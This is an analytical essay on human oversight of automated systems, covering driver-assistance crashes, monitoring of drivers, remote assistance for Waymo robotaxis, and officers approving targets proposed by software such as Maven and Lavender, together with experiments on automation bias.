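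The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. It had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two. The NTSB also mentioned weak oversight by Arizona and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

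Uber later brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber could have made most of the staffing and monitoring changes before the crash, without waiting for better software.

### Watching the driver

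A driver monitoring system automatically checks whether the driver is watching the road, which Uber rarely did. A camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's eyes and head, and the car sounds an alert if the driver looks away for too long. Some carmakers have instead used sensors that detect force on the steering wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while watching a film.

In 2024, a Ford using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph (120 km/h) at night in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda. BlueCruise had sounded an alert eight seconds before the crash, but three seconds later the Ford's driver was looking at the car's central screen again. The NTSB found that the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen and glanced at the road three times, for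 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset a timer that sounded an alert only after five seconds of looking away, so the system treated the driver as attentive.

Eight days later, in Philadelphia, an impaired driver using BlueCruise at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stopped cars, killing their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. A photograph from its camera showed the driver holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in an identical model, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

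Stricter rules exist elsewhere. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, requires top-rated cars to warn drivers after they have looked away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count, and none of the San Antonio driver's last three glances would have reset it. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such standard, although the NTSB first called for one in 2020. The NTSB has now asked for systems that add up short glances and can detect whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road.

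The case for stricter monitoring is strong, because it directly addresses the way supervision fails and cars already on sale have the necessary cameras. The two Ford crashes show that weak monitoring fails, but we can't infer from them how many crashes good monitoring would prevent. A driver can look up in response to an alert and still not understand what is in front of them.

### Tesla's driver assistance

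Tesla sells two systems that it says require a "fully attentive" driver. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also changes lanes and obeys traffic lights, but it is a Level 2 system despite its name. Since 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected such systems were in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Courts have also examined Tesla's part in such deaths, as in the Benavides case, which a later section covers.

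In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to make Autopilot do more to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA has since opened two investigations into Full Self-Driving, which focus more on what the car does. The first began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA escalated it in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million cars. The second began in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars, and concerns reports of cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 58 reports when it opened the second investigation, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese news agency report carried by Sina. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

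These investigations do not always find a serious danger. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because of "low demonstrated hazard" (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

Concern about inattention continued after the recall. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) says that Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers using hats or sunglasses to defeat it. The videos suggest that a driver can sleep while the car keeps going, at least for a while.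 They don't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed, and some of the videos may be staged.

A crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 shows the risk of blaming the software too quickly. A Tesla Model 3 went straight on at the end of a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). It was, but the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone.

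The data show that the driver pressed the pedal, but not why. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, the driver told police they had passed out, while their phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If the driver did pass out, the crash exposes a weakness in any car that always lets its driver override it, since the car would have treated the weight of an unconscious person's foot as an instruction.

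### Does supervised automation make driving safer?

Crashes like these do not show whether Level 2 systems make driving more dangerous overall, because nobody investigates the crashes that the systems prevent. The argument that they make driving safer is that a person and a machine can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an unaided driver misses one hazard in 1,000 and the machine misses one in 500. If the driver supervised as attentively as they drive, both would miss the same hazard once in 500,000. If the driver were so inattentive that they missed half of the hazards the machine misses, the pair would miss one in 1,000, the same as the driver alone. But if the machine missed only one in 5,000, the car would be safer than the unaided driver even if the supervisor were asleep. Supervision can therefore get much worse without making the car more dangerous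 than an ordinary one.

The available evidence fits the middle case best. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The NTSB reports that the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often, and the institute considered the systems more a convenience than a safety feature. All the cars were from 2019 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

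Crash reports cannot easily settle the question. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving Level 2 systems, about 85 percent of the total for all carmakers. But carmakers that detect more crashes also report more, and most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmitted automatically, while Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had gone off. NHTSA also doesn't require carmakers to report how far people drive with the systems on, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates from these reports.

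The evidence is much better for forward-collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, which leave the driving to the driver and activate only when a crash is close. These systems failed to prevent the two Ford crashes partly because radar often registers bridges and signs as obstacles, so carmakers may program the brakes to ignore stationary objects that only the radar has detected. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car at night at motorway speeds. The driver therefore had to watch for a hazard that the system was unlikely to detect. From September 2029, most new US cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), even in the dark. The NTSB calculated that braking from the same distance at 74 mph would cut the impact speed to about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less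 than 1 percent.

### The supervising driver and the control test

Drivers who supervise a Level 2 car easily pass three parts of the control test. They set the goal by choosing the destination and speed, they can change the outcome by braking or steering, and they can withdraw the delegation by pressing a button, with the only drawback that they then have to drive. This gives them far more authority over the car than the border officer has over a search.

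Seeing what happens is harder, because the driver can see the road but often cannot tell what the software has detected. If the software fails without warning, the driving seems normal until the car fails to slow down. The driver's ability to judge the situation in time depends on what they have been doing for the past half-minute. Someone who passes this part of the test when they leave home may fail it twenty minutes later, though neither the car nor their legal duties have changed. Drivers lose control passively in this way and can usually regain it by paying attention, but only if they realise in time that they need to.

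Unlike the driver, the manufacturer cannot intervene when a stopped car appears ahead, but it has years to decide how long drivers may look away, how fast the system may go and which features drivers may switch off. Ford, for example, let drivers using BlueCruise set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit and turn off automatic emergency braking. Ford was much less able to see the results of those decisions. It learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from a post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

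## Remote assistants for cars without drivers

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to catch its mistakes, so the company that runs it employs remote assistants to help when the software flags a situation as uncertain. This is control by exception, in which people deal only with the cases a machine refers to them. It spares assistants the long, uneventful monitoring during which many supervising drivers lose attention, but they aren't alerted to mistakes the software fails to detect.

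### How a car gets help

In early 2026 Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and six other companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In Motional's account, if one of its cars reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, the software stops the car and sends an assistant the view from the outside cameras and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and makes the manoeuvre only if it calculates that this is safe. If something is in the way, the car stays where it is, whatever the assistant suggested.

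Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, also has its software send requests when the car could proceed without help, and the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. An assistant spends a few seconds on a request and then waits in a pool for the next one, which will probably come from a different car. Drivers who have looked away need time to understand the road again, and assistants know even less about the situation at first because they saw none of the journey.

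The software therefore determines both when a person gets involved and whether the person's answer has any effect. The companies present the software's ability to override an answer as a safeguard, since the scene may change before the answer arrives. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that a car might reject everything an assistant can suggest and stay stuck.

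Tesla is the exception in letting remote assistants drive its cars. As a last resort, they can take over a car that has stopped or almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey that it had used the tool only in training.

### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, tends to put the worst interpretation on the companies' answers, because Markey is a critic of the industry and was preparing legislation to regulate remote assistance. But its main complaint, that all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, is fair.

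Waymo and Tesla replied that such details were trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo added that a count of requests reveals little when the software resolves most of them itself. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This drop is evidence of progress on obstacles, but it does not show how often the cars need help overall.

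Staffing figures also don't show how heavily the cars depend on assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The cars could still depend on them heavily. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer 1.4 million requests a week, about one for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate could be anywhere below that.

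Markey's office also objected to network delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds in one direction. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Delays matter less when an assistant responds to a request from a stationary car, because assessing the scene and replying already takes several seconds. They matter more for Tesla, because a car at 10 mph travels about 2.7 metres during a delay of 300 milliseconds each way. Tesla did not disclose its delays.

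About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. No other company in the inquiry uses assistants abroad. Waymo replied that it trains these assistants in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, retrains them every six months and leaves collisions and other complex emergencies to a team in the United States. It also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit the programme in 2025.

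### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt.

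Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt that cars ignore dangerous advice, and wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence or was looking at outdated images. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of workers abroad cannot explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

The case reveals a weakness in the safeguard. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself is much harder. In Austin the car had correctly stopped, and the remote assistant's answer made the outcome worse. But drivers at the scene did no better, as five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off.

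### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. The cars went through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the software sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer.

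In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that these requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights.

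Suppose 600 cars request help at the same moment and each request takes one of 70 assistants 30 seconds. The assistants need 600 × 30 / 70 = 257 seconds, or over four minutes, to clear the backlog, and more than half of the cars wait longer than two minutes. The same 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute, which is plenty when cars have separate problems, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked van, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Although it is sensible for one car to wait for confirmation, a whole fleet waiting at once can block a city.

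The calculation doesn't explain the longest delays. Even if all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 assistants working at that speed would have finished in six minutes. Smith suggests that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrived would not clear a jam if the car at the front of it was far down the queue for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

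*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it thought busy staff had left many incidents unrecorded.

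Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips, but Waymo still had to get its cars off the streets. A company can therefore suspend a service well before it has removed the cars, and the delay is longest when they are already stuck.

Waymo says its assistants advise the car and do not control it. That is reasonable for a suggestion about which lane to use, but a car that will not cross a junction until somebody answers needs approval, at least for that step. Smith argues that Level 3 may be a more appropriate classification than Level 4 for a car that pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, because the car has not dealt with the problem by itself.

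Waymo has since set up alerts for surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. It apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 but would not say how many extra staff it had hired, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. These changes address the failure that occurred, but an earthquake that also brought down the phone network would be harder to handle, because the cars could not reach an assistant.

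### Who could take the cars off the road

San Francisco had no power to suspend Waymo, because state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. During the power cut, the mayor had to contact the company directly. Austin's school district was in a similar position. Its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally, and from the start of the 2025 school year the district reported that Waymo cars were repeatedly passing its buses illegally. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

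Federal regulators were slow to solve the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software. The January incident happened a month later. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* that by November 2026 NHTSA was investigating whether the recall had worked.

Waymo's refusal would be easier to defend if its cars were safer around school buses than the drivers who would replace them, as Waymo maintained they were. Koopman estimated that the cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but presented this as a back-of-the-envelope figure, so it can't settle the dispute. Waymo was the company being asked to stop, and it also decided whether the evidence justified stopping.

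California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the authority that the district lacked. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company must prove that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return.

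The order came within a week of the Burlingame incident, but the problem had started earlier. Waymo had paused freeway trips in May, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed the trips later in the year. Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of error, because software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one is unlikely to request help.

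Although the DMV's authority ends at the state border, Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It then issued two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

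### The crash record

Waymo defends itself largely by citing its crash record. It told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 it was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury.

These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how well it matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads. They are still more informative than the crash counts for Level 2 systems, because Waymo knows how far its cars have driven without a driver. But a good average is compatible with a poor record in particular places. Waymo offered freeway trips in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so its overall rate may be a poor guide to its safety on freeways. Crash rates also exclude incidents such as delaying an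 ambulance or illegally passing a school bus, unless somebody is hit.

A regulator can restrict a driverless fleet where it performs badly and leave it running elsewhere, as the DMV's order did by closing the freeways to Waymo but not the city streets. One reader objected to Koopman's article, arguing that driverless cars might save many lives overall even if they did worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument against banning the cars altogether, but a weaker one against keeping them away from school buses for a few hours a day.

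### Four parties and the control test

The table shows how the control test applies to the people who direct Waymo's cars or have tried to. The entries for the company and the assistant are partly based on the San Francisco power cut.

| Can they... | Assistant | Company | California DMV | Austin school district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set the goal? | No | Yes | Only the conditions for operating | No |
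| see what happens? | Only what the car sends | Across the fleet, but not every mistake | Partly, and often after an incident | Yes, where a bus has cameras |
| judge it in time? | Usually, if the queue is short | Not always; it took nearly an hour to suspend service after requests surged | For later trips | For later trips |
| change the outcome? | Only if the software requests help and accepts the answer | Yes, through software and staffing | For later trips, through permit conditions | No |
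| withdraw at a bearable cost? | No | Yes, though clearing the streets takes time | Yes, within California | No; it can only ask |

Waymo's defenders and critics both give a great deal of attention to remote assistants, who have less control than anyone else who works on the system. The company has the most control, but it loses fares whenever it uses that control to stop its cars.

The school district has good evidence but no authority to act on it. Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to the cameras on its buses. Similar reports have emerged in Atlanta, but they depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi pass a bus. A regulator that relied on such reports could easily conclude that Atlanta's robotaxis drove better, when the city just had fewer cameras.

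## Human approval of targets proposed by software

A remote assistant for a driverless car deals only with problems that the car's software has detected. An officer who approves targets sees every target the software proposes, and nobody attacks until the officer approves. The officer can therefore, in principle, catch mistakes that the software does not detect. But the officer may approve almost everything, because the software has already done most of the choosing and leaves little time or information for disagreeing with it.

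### What reaches the officer

The main US program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises how the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described its use in 2026. Maven combined signs of enemy positions from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and generated attack plans.

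Software like this narrows the choice several times before anyone reviews a target. It determines which signals count as evidence, which objects look enough like targets to be listed, and which of those come first. The officer doesn't see the candidates the software dropped or any contradictory reports that never entered the system. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that putting a person only at the end of the process creates merely the appearance of control and draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data.

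Software can easily propose more targets than people can check. According to Newswav's *We want to use it for everything*, the then head of the US agency that analyses satellite images said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would require 167 people working without a break. But armies adopt such software partly to save staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 people presumably noticed errors while doing work that the software now does.

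Officers may also lack the knowledge to disagree. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that the person using a program rarely has enough expertise to audit its output, and that commanders have less time to understand its reasoning as decisions speed up. An officer who cannot find a fault in a proposal will usually find approving it easier than explaining a refusal. Better software adds to the problem, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

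### Experiments on automation bias

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). They make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite having good reason to follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst,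 and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. After adjusting for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that when the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people become overconfident about a technology when they know a little about it, then recognize its limits as they learn more.

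This curve measures willingness to take advice, not automation bias, because much of the advice was right. Someone who rarely changes their answer may be wisely sceptical or just stubborn. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence for the value of experience. Their accuracy with an algorithm's advice rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

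Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of lay respondents by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from the public. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, and people who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice about it. The experiment is therefore useful for showing how reliance varies with experience and confidence, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a trained officer would approve a bad target.

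Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025 and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the algorithm's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two.

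Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference between the groups. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

The study also reports that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure seems too high, because only about half of the trials offered correct advice, and participants would have had to reject it about nine times in ten. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

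Automation bias is probably worse for an approving officer than for the participants in this test. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice, while an officer starts with the software's proposal. They also made only ten decisions, with nobody waiting for them to finish, while an officer can make hundreds in a shift with others waiting. The test also could not measure errors of omission. The cadets' 8 percent is therefore encouraging evidence about training, but a poor estimate of how often officers approve bad targets in a war.

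### Lavender

The best-known account of approval becoming automatic concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), writing in +972 Magazine, reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said Lavender played a central part in the bombing and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They also said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the reasons for each selection or the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and described normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

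The sources also said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. At that rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. Checking that the target is male would reveal a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who shares a militant's name or a policeman whose habits resemble a militant's.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the checks would take 18,500 hours, which is nearly ten years' work for one person but under five weeks for a hundred. Proper checks would have taken much more labour, but a large army that was willing to wait could have done them. The officer who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit published a book in 2021 that described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. The book shows that a senior officer saw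 human approval as an obstacle, but it doesn't show how reviewers worked two years later.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt part of the testimony. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that the report of reviewers having only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

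The Guardian published the same officers' accounts in April 2024, but +972 had shared them with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so its report was not independent corroboration. The army has not published records of how long reviewers took or how many names they rejected. The testimony deserves considerable weight because it is first-hand, detailed and damaging to the people who gave it, but it cannot establish that every unit worked this way.

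The two accounts are more consistent than they seem. Commanders who accept a low level of confidence make much of the decision before any name reaches a reviewer, as border police do when they set the threshold for searching passengers. A reviewer who spends ten minutes confirming that a name meets a low standard is still approving a target on weak evidence. According to The Conversation, another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when marked people went home, often to their families. The danger to other people therefore depended on a later step that a reviewer checking a name might never see.

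### The war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven software, and that the number reached 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, puts the total at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of these strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that an officer used its map to plan the attack.

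The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Comparing this number with the number of strikes does not establish that officers approved nearly every target, because the two numbers may be versions of the same one and the military has not disclosed how many proposals officers rejected.

The most closely studied mistake happened that first morning. According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, at least two missiles hit an elementary school and a pharmacy in the town of Minab, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. By June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians there, but it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

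The public evidence includes commercial satellite images from 2018, which showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch on a site that the US military had classified as a military facility years before. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Gabor Rona says he thinks the mission could have made a more convincing legal case. A finding of recklessness does not require showing that AI caused the mistake.

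Most of what we know about the software comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts have changed. According to Gizmodo, officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was "unlikely" to be AI and was probably human error. Futurism describes a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that by July military leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

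In September officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry gave a fuller account. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter, overstates the officials' account, because they also blamed old images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

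If the officials are right, the staff who expected a warning made an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment could not measure. They took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, but the software may never have checked it. The officials did not say that whoever approved the strike also expected a warning, so it is an inference that the same error affected the approval.

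Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is likely, but it leaves open whether that person could have known better. More time with the same file would not have helped reviewers who had outdated information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that they had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared old images with new ones.

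Evidence from other conflicts is thinner. The Brennan Center lists Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen among the places where Maven has been used. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid in Syria during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia after its introduction there in 2017. But the military keeps secret which strikes AI assisted, so comparing the periods before and after its introduction cannot separate its effect from other changes in the war.

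### What a review adds

Human review is useful only if the reviewer rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than sound ones. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets rejected | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Rejects 5% of wrong and 5% of sound targets | 95 | 45 | 10% |
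| Rejects 60% of wrong and 10% of sound targets | 40 | 90 | 4.7% |
| Two independent reviewers, each rejecting 60% and 10% | 16 | 171 | 2.1% |

A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of both the correct and the incorrect targets in a set of 1,000 turns down 50 proposals and may look conscientious. But rejecting 50 at random would be just as effective, and an approved target is as likely to be wrong as it was before the review.

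The reviewer who catches 60 percent prevents 60 wrong attacks and gives up 90 sound ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong attack is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed target (90 divided by 60). A second reviewer prevents 24 more wrong attacks and gives up 81 more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is more than about 3.4 times as bad. The second reviewer is easily worth having when a mistake would kill a family and the army can look at a rejected target again the next day, but the case is harder when the target is a missile launcher about to fire.

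Suppose 30 of the 100 mistakes come from outdated records and look correct on the screen. A reviewer who caught every visible mistake would still approve those 30, and so would a second and third reviewer reading the same record. Only someone with an independent source, such as a recent photograph, could find them.

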